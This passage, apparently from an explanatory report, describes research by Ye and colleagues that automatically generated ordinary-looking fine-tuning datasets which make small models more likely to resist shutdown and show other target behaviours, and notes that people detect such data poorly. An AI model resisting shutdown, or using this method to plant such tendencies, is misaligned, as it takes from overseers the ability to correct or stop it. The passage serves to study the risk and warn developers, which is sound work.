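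Ye and colleagues automated the search for such data. In one method, they started with short descriptions of possible datasets, had a model write out each dataset, trained a small model on it and tested the result. They slightly changed the descriptions that worked well and used them in the next round. Each finished dataset has only about 150 questions and answers. Ye and colleagues kept a dataset only if it made the target behaviour clearly more frequent than before and at least three test answers showed that behaviour.

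The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown. It used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets also worked on models of other sizes and from other developers. The threshold for keeping a dataset is low, so the collection shows that ordinary-looking data can push a model towards resisting shutdown, but not that the push is strong.

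People are bad at spotting such data. When Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to pick which behaviour a dataset would induce, they were right 63% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. A company could train a model on customer service replies, find nothing about shutdown in any of them, and still end up with a model that is slower to stop. The company would find out only by testing the model again after training, with the request worded in more than one way.
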